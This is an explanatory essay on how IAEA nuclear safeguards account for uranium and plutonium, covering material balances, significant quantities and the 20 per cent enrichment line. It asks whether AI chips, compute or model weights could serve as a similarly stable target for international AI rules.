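# Nuclear safeguards and other regimes that control stable physical targets, and whether AI has an equivalent

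## Regulating a material instead of a technology

Nuclear safeguards are the measures the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The IAEA, founded in 1957, is an autonomous body within the United Nations system. Its inspectors visit power stations, fuel plants and laboratories, measure the uranium and plutonium there, and compare the results with what each government has declared. The IAEA reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. The legal basis for most of this work is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970.

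The technology around the material has changed greatly since then. In 1970 most enriched uranium came from vast gaseous diffusion plants that used enormous amounts of electricity; centrifuges have replaced them. Weapons laboratories used to check warheads by detonating one, and now rely on computer simulation. Reactor builders are introducing small modular, molten-salt and pebble-bed designs, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative's tutorial *Treaty Verification* lists among the current challenges for inspectors. But inspectors still count uranium and plutonium. The IAEA's Statute, approved in 1956, classes plutonium-239, uranium-233 and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233 as "special fissionable material", and the IAEA (2022) kept that definition when it revised its *Safeguards Glossary*.

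A common explanation for why nuclear safeguards have lasted is that they control a material and mostly leave the design of the machines alone. If that is right, it matters for artificial intelligence, where critics often complain that the technology will change faster than international rules can.

### The pacing objection

Wallach and Marchant (2019), in *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics*, describe a "pacing problem" in which legislatures and agencies follow slow procedures and a fast-moving technology reaches society before they finish. If a government does rush a rule through, the rule will probably be "obsolete by the time the ink dries".

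The pacing objection is that international rules on a fast-moving technology will be obsolete by the time they apply. Treaties should fare worse than statutes in this respect, since nobody can outvote a state that refuses to sign. A participant quoted in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, thought the pacing problem was probably the greatest challenge of all. In *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026), the former Spanish foreign minister Ana Palacio describes AI as advancing much faster than society's capacity to absorb change. Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, find that international institutions lack the speed and technical capacity to keep up, and that spending cuts are widening the gap.

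A rule goes out of date only when the thing it regulates does. A treaty based on counting uranium doesn't need rewriting for each new type of centrifuge, as a treaty limiting one type would have. A *stable target* is something a rule measures and controls that changes much more slowly than the technology that uses it.

The early history of safeguards offers a small test of this. The IAEA's first safeguards document, in 1961, covered only small reactors. Its Board of Governors, which sets policy, extended it to large reactors in 1964 and by 1968 had approved a complete redesign that also covered reprocessing, conversion and fuel fabrication plants. By contrast, the model agreement that followed the NPT covers all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whatever the plant, and governments still sign agreements based on it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and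 Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains the same sequence differently, arguing that states got used to inspection gradually and that each weak system prepared the ground for a stronger one. Both explanations are probably right.

Even if the reply is sound, it answers only half of the objection, because a stable target can keep a slow rule from being obsolete when it arrives but does not make it arrive sooner. According to the US Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*, Ireland's delegation first proposed a UN resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, the General Assembly adopted it in 1961, negotiations began in earnest in 1965, and the NPT took effect in 1970. Those twelve years of diplomacy did not make the treaty's content obsolete, because plutonium had not changed. But France tested its first bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and the treaty's definition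 of a nuclear-weapon state had to include both.

### The argument in four premises

Carried over to AI, the reply becomes an argument by analogy, with the fourth premise drawn from the other three:

1. Regimes such as nuclear safeguards lasted because their target changes slowly.
2. That target is necessary for the harm, hard to make, measurable, and needed in a roughly fixed amount.
3. AI has an input or a product with the same properties.
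4. So rules on that input or product would stay useful as AI changes.

Premise 1 makes a causal claim, but the regime may have lasted for other reasons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, reports one rival explanation, that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop further spread. On this account, the superpowers' shared interest explains the regime, and the material was only a convenient thing to control.

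A stable target is not enough by itself to hold a treaty together. The NPT has come under strain even though uranium has not changed. Its eleventh review conference ended in May 2026 in deadlock over Iran, and Goodman (2026) recounts in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* that regional disputes had also wrecked the conferences of 2015 and 2022. On 12 November 2026 Iran's Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called on the authorities to consider leaving the treaty, 刁 and 沙达提 (2026) reported for Xinhua in *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》*. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces had no expiry date, and it ended for political reasons rather than because missile technology changed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty on AI, gives it as an example of collapse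 by withdrawal, because the United States left in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance.

The evidence for premise 2 is better. Baker gives two reasons why the IAEA concentrates on uranium and plutonium. First, getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step towards a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Second, both elements are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add that having weapon design information has often not been enough for a country to build a weapon. Nuclear weapons secrets have leaked repeatedly, and the controls on material have continued to matter.

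Most of the disagreement is over premise 3. Writers who accept it usually have AI chips in mind. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" that copies the NPT's restriction on exports to countries outside safeguards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the structural parallels between chips and nuclear material are real, but gives equal weight to the differences. In the works that Hatz reviewed, the speed of AI development is a common objection to an "IAEA for AI". Critics who raise it either reject premise 3 or have not considered a rule that applies to hardware but not software.

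Under Premise 4, a rule can be "useful" even if some countries evade it or no country adopts it. The obstacles that Chatham House puts first have little to do with speed: the United States sees no reason to bind by treaty an industry it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Even a perfectly stable target would not change either position.

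### Nuclear material and the three treaties

Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235. Uranium-235 is *fissile*, meaning that neutrons of any energy, including slow ones, can split its nucleus, so enough of it can sustain a chain reaction. *Enrichment* means raising the share of uranium-235, and the word also refers to the resulting percentage. The IAEA classes uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent as low-enriched and uranium at 20 per cent or above as high-enriched. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to around 5 per cent or less.

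Plutonium, the other main fissile material, occurs in nature only in traces. Reactors make it from uranium-238, and a *reprocessing* plant can separate it from the spent fuel. So a country with a full civil nuclear industry owns much of the equipment it would need for a weapons programme. Baker notes that operators can also rearrange the centrifuges that make reactor fuel to produce weapon-usable uranium.

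Governments began signing the NPT in July 1968. It took effect in March 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. At least 190 states have joined. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, all of which had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises in Article II not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and in Article III accepts IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. In return, Article IV recognises a right to civil nuclear energy, and Article VI commits all parties to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

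Two other treaties deal with whole classes of weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. It has more than 185 members but no inspectorate. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993, entered into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Its inspectors, from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, work from *schedules*, which are lists of substances and families of substances that carry specific duties. Both conventions also contain a *general purpose criterion*, a rule that bans any agent held for a hostile purpose, whether or not it is on a list.

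### Chips, compute and weights

For AI, the physical object is the *AI chip*, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of machine learning. Developers build their largest models on tens of thousands of these chips, wired together in data centres. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 chips would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking and cooling.

*Training* is the process that produces a model, and *training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. For notable systems, training compute doubled about every six months between 2010 and early 2023. Regulators have used it to decide which models a rule covers, and one threshold is 10^26 operations. *Inference compute* is the computing power used to run a model after training. Sastry and colleagues estimate that a single copy of a large model might need only a few dozen chips, though a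 company serving many users needs thousands.

Training produces a file of numbers called the *model weights*. Anyone who has the file can run the model without paying to train it again.

Chips and compute are different targets for regulation, though they are easy to confuse. An inspector can count chips, but compute consists of operations, which leave no material to weigh once they are over.

### Six tests of a stable target

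Premise 2 names four properties. Nuclear inspectors rely on two more, and both become doubtful once the target is a computer or a file. That gives six tests for any candidate:

1. *Necessity*: nobody can do the harm without the target. There is no nuclear weapon without fissile material.
2. *Difficulty of production*: making the target takes a large, slow and costly effort. Enrichment and reprocessing need industrial plants, which few countries have.
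3. *Measurability*: outsiders can establish how much of it there is. Inspectors can weigh a can of uranium oxide, read its radiation and send a sample to a laboratory.
4. *A fixed relation between amount and harm*: a given quantity makes about the same harm possible from one decade to the next. For plutonium the IAEA works with 8 kilograms, its "significant quantity".
5. *Separability*: inspectors can tell the dangerous form or use from the ordinary one. An instrument can distinguish reactor fuel at 5 per cent enrichment from uranium at 90 per cent.
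6. *Conservation*: nobody can copy it. If plutonium has gone to a secret site, the declared store is short by the same amount.

A target can pass some of these tests and fail others. Information about bomb design passes the necessity test but fails the conservation test. So did the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. Electricity is necessary for training an AI model and very easy to measure, but a kilowatt-hour that trains a model looks like any other. Even nuclear material meets some of the tests only partly. Uranium ore is not especially hard to obtain, which is one reason the strictest controls fall on enriched uranium and separated plutonium. Separability is also imperfect, because some research and naval reactors run on high-enriched fuel.

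The test most relevant to pacing is whether the relation between amount and harm is fixed. If it isn't, someone has to keep changing the threshold, and the pacing objection returns. Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing hardware, concede that compute thresholds and lists of controlled technology can become outdated fairly quickly. An outdated control may miss something newly dangerous or keep restricting what anyone can buy on the open market. They recommend a review at least once a year, whereas nobody reviews the mass of plutonium in a bomb that often.

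Whether inspection can work depends on separability and conservation. On separability, *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) compares a nuclear plant, where an inspector can measure enrichment and learn something about its purpose, with a data centre, where an inspector would find no physical trace distinguishing a permitted computation from a prohibited one. Material accounting relies on conservation, because removing material leaves a shortfall in the books, while copying a file leaves none. Sastry and colleagues discuss this lack of conservation as the "copy problem": once someone has downloaded a file, they can easily share it, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

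### Limits, purposes and designs

Drafters who want to restrain a technology have other things to write into a rule besides a material, and these age differently.

A *performance limit* caps what a device may do. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union prohibited nuclear tests above a set energy but left each side free to build the device as it liked. In Baker's AI example, developers would stop training a large model once its skill at cyberattack reached some level on an objective benchmark. Such a limit still applies when designs change, but it weakens when engineers learn to do the same damage below the cap or when the measure stops tracking the danger.

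A threshold of training compute is harder to classify. It resembles a limit on material because it is a quantity of something used up, but where regulators use it as a proxy for what the finished model can do, it goes out of date as a performance limit does. The same applies to a cap on the size of training runs, such as the one the United States and China agree to in a scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

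A *rule on a design* prescribes how something must look or work. The 1991 START treaty required different types of missile to have distinguishing features, so that inspectors or analysts with satellite images could tell them apart. This suited two countries with known arsenals of large objects that took years to build, but a similar rule would be a poor fit for software because developers may release a new version every few weeks.

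A *ban on a purpose* needs little updating as technology changes. The Biological Weapons Convention does not need amending when biologists find a new way to make a toxin, because it prohibits the hostile purpose whatever the method. The older IAEA agreements still in force in India, Pakistan and Israel likewise forbid using the listed items to further any military purpose. But inspectors cannot measure a purpose as they can the mass or radiation of a material, so they have to measure something else to check compliance.

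The NPT pairs a ban with a material that inspectors can measure. Article II forbids making nuclear weapons, but a government can intend to make them for years without any instrument detecting it. Article III therefore has inspectors measure uranium and plutonium, and the IAEA's accounting relies on measuring material instead of intent.

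## How the IAEA accounts for nuclear material

Article III of the NPT leaves the details of safeguards to an agreement between each state and the IAEA. The model for those agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. An agreement on this model is called a *comprehensive safeguards agreement*, and by the IAEA's count, 182 states had one in force in 2024.

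The objective in paragraph 28 is for the IAEA to detect in good time any diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material from peaceful activities to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown". The risk of early detection should also deter governments from trying. A significant quantity is roughly the amount of material for which the possibility of making one bomb cannot be ruled out.

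Because of the words "or for purposes unknown", inspectors don't have to prove what missing material was used for. If 10 kilograms of plutonium went missing from a fuel plant, the IAEA would only have to establish that it had left peaceful use and that the government couldn't show where it was. Without those words, the IAEA would need evidence that the plutonium went into a weapon, so it would have to find a secret workshop and recognise what people were making there. Inspectors therefore have to be good at measuring plutonium, but they don't have to understand warheads or guess the government's intentions.

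"Diversion" is not a term of art, as the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) points out, and lawyers still debate what counts as non-compliance because the IAEA's basic documents differ in their wording. But under paragraph 19, the Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council if it finds that the IAEA "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion". The IAEA therefore has less to prove than a criminal prosecutor, though the Board must first give the state a reasonable chance to reassure it.

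The current example is Iran, where the IAEA stopped verification when Israeli and US attacks on nuclear facilities began in June 2025. In January 2026 the IAEA (2026) told Iran that without declarations, reports and access, it could not conclude that no declared material had been diverted. The IAEA did not have to allege that Iran was building a weapon to give this warning.

### From declaration to material balance

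The accounts start with the state, which must run a national system for recording nuclear material. Its first report to the IAEA lists all material subject to safeguards and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which its safeguards agreement takes effect. The report excludes ore and material still in ore processing. Uranium enters the full accounts once it is pure enough to be enriched or made into fuel.

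The government also describes each facility, and the IAEA uses the description to divide the site into *material balance areas*. These are accounting zones where it is possible to measure every transfer in or out and determine the stock inside. A zone may be a whole reactor or one part of a factory. If a process step is commercially secret, the state can ask for a special zone around it, so that inspectors measure what enters and leaves without studying the process. Each zone has *key measurement points*, inside it or at its edge, where the material is in a form that instruments can measure. Examples are a storage room and the point where a solution enters a plant.

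Operators then keep books much as a warehouse does. They record plutonium and enriched uranium in grams, and natural uranium in kilograms. The state reports each month's changes within 30 days of the month's end. Periodically, and usually about once a year, the operator takes a *physical inventory* by measuring everything actually present. Inspectors compare the result with the books:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

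- PB is the physical inventory at the beginning of the period.
- X is the sum of all increases, such as imports, deliveries from other zones and plutonium newly made in a reactor.
- Y is the sum of all decreases, such as shipments, measured waste and material that nuclear reactions have turned into something else.
- PE is the physical inventory at the end.

The term in brackets is the *book inventory*, the stock that should be there. MUF, or *material unaccounted for*, is the book inventory minus the stock the operator found, and it can be negative.

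MUF would be of little use if the IAEA took the operator's figures on trust, because a state that had removed plutonium could report a false PE. So inspectors check the records, watch operators calibrate their instruments, make their own measurements and take duplicate samples for the IAEA's laboratories. INFCIRC/153 limits routine inspections to agreed "strategic points". It also requires a week's notice at most facilities and 24 hours' notice at plants handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, though inspectors may make some visits unannounced.

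The document also limits inspections according to how dangerous the material is. A reactor can receive at most 50 inspector-days a year, while the limit for a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent is at least 450. A facility with five *effective kilograms* or less gets at most one routine inspection a year. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to 1 per cent or more, the weight in kilograms is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 5 per cent therefore counts as 0.25 effective kilograms, and the same weight at 90 per cent counts as 81.

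At the end of the cycle, the IAEA sends the state a statement for each material balance area, giving the material unaccounted for (MUF) and its limits of accuracy.

### Counting fuel assemblies

A light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, is fairly easy to account for. Its fuel arrives in sealed *assemblies*, bundles of metal rods that carry serial numbers, and the operator has no ordinary reason to take them apart. This is *item accounting*. Take an invented reactor with 157 assemblies in the core, 43 fresh ones in store and 600 spent ones in the cooling pool, which makes 800. Over the year 60 arrive, 40 leave for a storage site, and inspectors count 820 at the end:

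MUF = (800 + 60 − 40) − 820 = 0

A count has no measurement error, so the difference between the recorded and counted number of assemblies should be exactly zero. If inspectors count only 819, either an assembly is missing or someone has made a mistake, and the operator has to find out which.

A count can't establish that all the objects in the pool are real. A typical spent assembly from a large reactor of this kind holds 4 or 5 kilograms of plutonium, so two of them contain about a significant quantity. A state could take two and leave dummies in their place. Inspectors have instruments that can tell spent fuel from a dummy, but testing takes time. If they test 100 of the 600 assemblies at random, the chance of finding at least one of the two dummies, called the *detection probability*, is only about 31 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, they would have to test 410. Inspectors would therefore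 rather seal a full store once than test its contents again on every visit.

### Measuring powder, gas and solution

Enrichment, fuel-fabrication and reprocessing plants handle nuclear material in bulk. The operator weighs containers, takes samples and has a laboratory measure how much plutonium or uranium the samples contain, and each step has some error. Some material also sticks to the inside of pipes and filters. As a result, material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never zero at these plants, even if everyone is honest.

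Consider an invented plant that makes fuel from plutonium powder. It starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500, ships 490 and finds 107 at the end:

MUF = (100 + 500 − 490) − 107 = 3 kg

Whether 3 kilograms matters depends on how well the plant can measure. Suppose the standard error is 0.3 per cent on receipts and shipments and 0.5 per cent on the two inventories, and that the errors are independent. They combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

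σ = √(1.5² + 1.47² + 0.5² + 0.54²) ≈ 2.2 kg

The IAEA then needs a threshold above which it treats a MUF as suspicious. If it accepts a 5 per cent chance of a *false alarm*, meaning an alarm when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645σ, or about 3.7 kilograms. The 3 kilograms in the example is below this threshold. If someone had taken 8 kilograms, the MUF would exceed the threshold about 97 times in 100.

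Accepting a 10 per cent false-alarm rate would lower the threshold to about 2.9 kilograms, and the same MUF would set off an alarm. The lower threshold would catch smaller thefts, but across a hundred zones where nothing was stolen it would also produce about ten false alarms a year, each of which could cause a diplomatic incident. With the threshold at 3.7 kilograms, a theft of 3 kilograms a year would go undetected more often than not. Evaluators therefore also look at how MUF adds up over several years. But measurement bias adds up too. A scale that reads 0.2 per cent heavy on receipts creates a false loss of a kilogram every year.

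The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. If the invented plant received and shipped ten times as much material, using the same instruments, σ would rise to about 21 kilograms. The threshold would then be about 35 kilograms, and the chance that a loss of 8 kilograms triggers the alarm would fall to roughly 10 per cent. Real large reprocessing plants have this problem, so even a stable target can become harder to measure as an industry grows.

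### Seals, cameras and deadlines

Because measurement is expensive and imperfect, INFCIRC/153 pairs it with *containment and surveillance*. After verifying a container, an inspector closes it with a numbered seal designed to reveal tampering. If the seal is intact on the next visit, the inspector can normally accept the earlier measurement. Cameras monitor places such as cooling pools, where seals would get in the way of operators who need to move things. In 2025 the IAEA verified more than 24,000 seals and maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

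Inspectors use *environmental sampling* to find out what people have been doing in a building. They wipe surfaces with a cloth and send the dust to a laboratory. According to Georgia Tech, a particle smaller than a speck of dust can reveal the enrichment level of uranium, although the analysis takes days or weeks. If a plant has declared only 5 per cent enrichment, one particle at 60 per cent needs explaining even when the books balance. The laboratories receive the samples without the name of the site, according to *The work of nuclear safeguards inspectors*, a page from Foro Nuclear, the Spanish nuclear industry association. By its own figures, the IAEA collected 600 environmental samples and 565 samples of nuclear material in 2023.

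All of this has to happen fast enough to count as "timely detection", so the IAEA has set goals for how soon it should notice the loss of a significant quantity:

- One month for high-enriched uranium and separated plutonium, which a state could turn into a weapon most quickly.
- Three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, which the state would have to separate first.
- One year for natural and low-enriched uranium, which would need enriching or a spell in a reactor.

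A yearly inventory is enough for the one-year goal but far too infrequent for separated plutonium, so inspectors have to make interim checks or rely on seals and cameras between inventories.

The IAEA badly missed the one-month goal in Iran. On 30 July 2025, nearly seven weeks after inspections stopped, the IAEA (2025) reminded the government that a check of its high-enriched uranium was overdue. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the attacks. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) reports that inspectors on a new visit would first check whether the seals were intact and whether anything was missing. Inspectors don't know where the uranium is or how much survived, and they can restore the accounts only by measuring it again.

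### Checking the design of the plant

The legal target of safeguards is mainly nuclear material, but the IAEA also examines the technology used to handle it. Under INFCIRC/153, a government must send the IAEA design information as early as possible before nuclear material enters a new facility. This information covers the plant's capacity and layout, the route the material takes and the operator's accounting procedures. The state must also report relevant modifications early enough for the IAEA to adjust its methods. Inspectors can visit to check that the building matches the information provided, a process the IAEA calls *design information verification*.

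The formula works only if the IAEA knows every way material can enter or leave a plant. If a plant has an outlet that is missing from its drawings, material can leave without being recorded as a removal (Y). If an operator puts undeclared uranium into a reactor, the reactor can make plutonium that is never recorded as an addition (X).

Different types of plant need different safeguards measures. Inspectors can seal a reactor's lid between refuellings, but a centrifuge hall runs continuously, so they need to monitor the gas. For decades the IAEA therefore wrote a model approach for each type of facility. Since 2011, according to its glossary, it has moved from these models towards an approach for each state that considers all of the country's nuclear activities together. This change did not give the IAEA any new legal rights.

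INFCIRC/153 was written to allow for changes in method. The working details of each agreement go into Subsidiary Arrangements, which the IAEA and the state can revise without amending the agreement. Paragraph 6 also requires the IAEA to take full account of new safeguards technology. The basic text can therefore stay the same, but the IAEA's technical staff still have to work out how to measure the material in every new kind of plant, and they prefer to start before construction begins. Madden's *Viewpoint*, an article by an IAEA safeguards evaluator, describes efforts to have companies build safeguards into their designs.

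### What lies outside the accounts

According to Madden, the IAEA implements safeguards in 192 states in 2026, up from the 191 where Xinhua reports that it carried out verification in 2025. The IAEA's *Nuclear Verification* lists 230,754 significant quantities of nuclear material under safeguards in 2022. Much of that is plutonium inside spent fuel, which inspectors can account for by counting.

However, the scope of safeguards varies between states. The five nuclear-weapon states choose which facilities to offer, and the IAEA selects from their lists, so their weapons stocks are outside the accounts. In India, Pakistan and Israel, inspectors check only the items that each agreement names. In 2024, fifteen states with little or no declared material still had the old version of the simplified agreement, and the IAEA draws no conclusion about those states.

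A state can also ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material from safeguards. The limits are one kilogram in total of special fissionable material, with uranium counted at less than its full weight, and ten tonnes of natural uranium. Safeguards end on material that has been used up or diluted beyond recovery.

A larger omission is weapon design, because INFCIRC/153 applies safeguards to nuclear material. A team that simulates a warhead on a computer, or tests its conventional explosives without uranium, does not appear in the accounts. Inspectors can notice such a programme only once it needs material. Accounting for declared stocks also can't reveal a stock the state never declared, a weakness the Additional Protocol of 1997 is meant to address.

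Paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153 leaves a gap in safeguards by letting a state withdraw nuclear material to fuel a submarine. The NPT permits this because it forbids nuclear explosives but not all military uses of nuclear energy. The state has to tell the IAEA what it is doing, promise not to use the material for explosives and agree with the IAEA on how long safeguards will be suspended. The IAEA learns the total quantity and composition of the withdrawn material, but it has no right to approve the military activity or see classified details of it. Safeguards resume when the material returns to peaceful use.

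Australia, which plans to acquire nuclear-powered submarines, is negotiating such an arrangement. *Agenda item 5(c): The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) refers to continuing consultations with the IAEA on how to verify the programme. The IAEA's Board has also been considering reports on Brazil's plans. Verification is difficult because some submarine reactors run on weapon-grade uranium and can go decades without refuelling. During that time, the fuel would stay in the IAEA's records as a quantity reported by the state, and inspectors would have no routine way to measure it.

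## Where the nuclear thresholds come from

Under INFCIRC/153 the IAEA has to detect the loss of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the document has no figure for any of them. The values that inspectors use today are in the IAEA's glossary:

| Material | Significant quantity |
|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 |
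| High-enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural and depleted | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes of thorium |

The IAEA calls the first three *direct-use* materials because a state could use them in a nuclear explosive without further enriching them or transforming them in a reactor. Low-enriched uranium and thorium would need that processing first, so their values are higher. The 10-tonne value for natural uranium is roughly equivalent to the 75-kilogram value, since 10 tonnes contains about 70 kilograms of uranium-235.

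A significant quantity is a planning figure that includes an allowance for material lost in conversion and manufacturing. It is easy to confuse with a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction and depends on physical factors such as the material's shape and density. A significant quantity is also not the least material a bomb needs. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, corrects writers who describe it that way and warns that if a bomb could be made with less, safeguards arguably have a "hole".

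### How the IAEA got its numbers

The IAEA asked a standing group of technical advisers to define the term. They worked on it for several years and submitted their estimates in 1977, as Cochran (2005) recounts in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. The advisers offered the values as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such. It published its first safeguards glossary in 1980, and the values for uranium have not changed since.

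In the declassified paper *US Position on IAEA Safeguards Effectiveness Principles*, Shea and Smith (1978) briefed the commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) on a State Department cable of October 1977. The cable proposed thresholds of 8 kilograms for plutonium and uranium-233, 25 kilograms for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, 75 kilograms for uranium-235 in less enriched uranium, and 20 tonnes for thorium. The United States would also have accepted 100 kilograms instead of 75. The cable capped the total weight of uranium at 20 tonnes because a state could already exempt that much depleted uranium from safeguards. According to Shea and Smith, "no formal study or analyses had been conducted" to arrive at the criteria.

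The cable shows that one of the most influential governments settled on the same numbers without a study to support them. It doesn't prove that the IAEA's values came from Washington, since the State Department sent it too late for the advisers' September meeting, which it was meant to inform.

The NRC's staff objected that 75 kilograms was disproportionately small compared with 25, because nobody could make a bomb directly from the less enriched material. They concluded that either the 75 was too low or the 25 was too high. They also doubted that inspectors could detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium in any country with a reprocessing plant handling 100 tonnes a year or more. The staff wanted goals that inspectors could reach within a reasonable time, while the State Department argued that a goal should not be relaxed merely because inspectors couldn't yet meet it.

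### Why 8 kilograms has not become 4

Later critics have mostly argued that the values for direct-use materials are too high. Moore notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The Natural Resources Defense Council, the American environmental group behind Cochran's work, called the IAEA's values technically indefensible and proposed cutting the plutonium and highly enriched uranium values by a factor of about eight. Moore also cites a 2016 review in which Goddard, Solodov and Fedchenko compared the IAEA's values with national regulators' categories and concluded that the IAEA may be too lax about some materials and disproportionately strict about others.

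Changing the numbers would not require a new treaty, since the glossary has no legal status. The main obstacle is cost. Moore reasons that inspectors must visit often enough that nobody can remove a significant quantity between visits, so halving the plutonium value would mean inspecting about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money, and its member states would have to agree to pay.

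"Twice as often" is a rule of thumb, and the actual extra work would depend on the plant. In the cooling pool described earlier, two spent fuel assemblies held about one significant quantity. If the significant quantity were 4 kilograms, inspectors would be looking for one dummy instead of two among the 600 assemblies. For a 90 per cent chance of finding it, they would have to test 540 assemblies instead of 410, about a third more. In the invented plutonium plant, with the alarm threshold at 3.7 kilograms, a loss of 8 kilograms would be detected about 97 times in 100, but a loss of 4 kilograms only about 56 times. Because the problem is measurement error, extra visits alone wouldn't fix it. The operator would need better instruments or more frequent inventories.

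So the IAEA could fairly easily adopt a lower number and then fail to meet it. This is a reason to keep the present value, but it is unrelated to how much plutonium a bomb needs.

### The 20 per cent line

Uranium is the harder case, because enrichment rises continuously but the rules change abruptly at 20 per cent. A hundred kilograms of uranium enriched to 19.9 per cent contains 19.9 kilograms of uranium-235, about a quarter of a significant quantity. At 20 per cent, the same weight of uranium counts as four-fifths of a significant quantity, and the IAEA's goal for detecting its loss drops from a year to a month. The "effective kilograms" that INFCIRC/153 uses to limit inspections do not jump at 20 per cent, and come to 3.96 for the first batch and 4.00 for the second.

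*On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium* (Brown and Glaser, 2016) traces the line to a 1954 memorandum. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme was about to export research reactors whose fuel had to be "of less than weapons grade", but nobody had officially defined that phrase. Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged uranium enriched up to 10 per cent to be safe in any quantity. He would accept up to 20 per cent if each country's total stayed below a cap, because that limit would only slightly worsen the reactors' cost or performance.

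The cap didn't last. Hafstad had expected most customers to want very small reactors, but American companies sold larger ones, and a single one could hold about as much fuel as the cap allowed. In 1958 the United States gave up the 20 per cent limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium. It had exported almost 18 tonnes by 1978, when worries about proliferation led it to start a programme to bring research reactors back below 20 per cent, but nobody revived the cap. In 1980 an international study led by the IAEA recommended 20 per cent or less for research reactors as a "fully adequate isotopic barrier".

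The 1977 cable shows that the threshold was still undecided. Washington preferred 10 per cent but would accept 20. The NRC's staff favoured 20, mainly because American domestic rules already used it.

Technical reasons also support a threshold close to 20 per cent, at least for research reactors. *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors* (Glaser, 2006) reviews the reasons for choosing a level just below it, considering both the fresh fuel a reactor needs and the plutonium that builds up inside it. Less enriched fuel contains more uranium-238, which reactors turn into plutonium, so lowering the enrichment makes the fresh fuel less useful for weapons but can increase the amount of plutonium produced. A compromise between the two risks makes sense, but the right level depends on the kind of reactor.

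### The dispute over HALEU

For decades the exact position of the 20 per cent line mattered little, because few reactors used fuel just below it. That is changing with *high-assay low-enriched uranium*, or HALEU, usually defined as uranium enriched to between 5 and 20 per cent. More than half of the small modular reactors in development need it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*, though only Russia and China can produce it at scale so far.

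To catch up, the US Department of Energy awarded $2.7 billion in enrichment contracts in January 2026, including $1.8 billion for HALEU, as the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). One of the recipients, General Matter, is preparing its Kentucky site to produce HALEU but does not yet have a licence to do so. Private companies have also started placing orders. In November 2026 the enrichment company Urenco agreed to supply the Swedish developer Blykalla, in what the World Nuclear News article *Urenco, Blykalla sign HALEU deal* (2026) calls the first such contract for a commercial lead-cooled reactor. Demand is still uncertain because many of the reactors that would use HALEU exist only as plans and applications.

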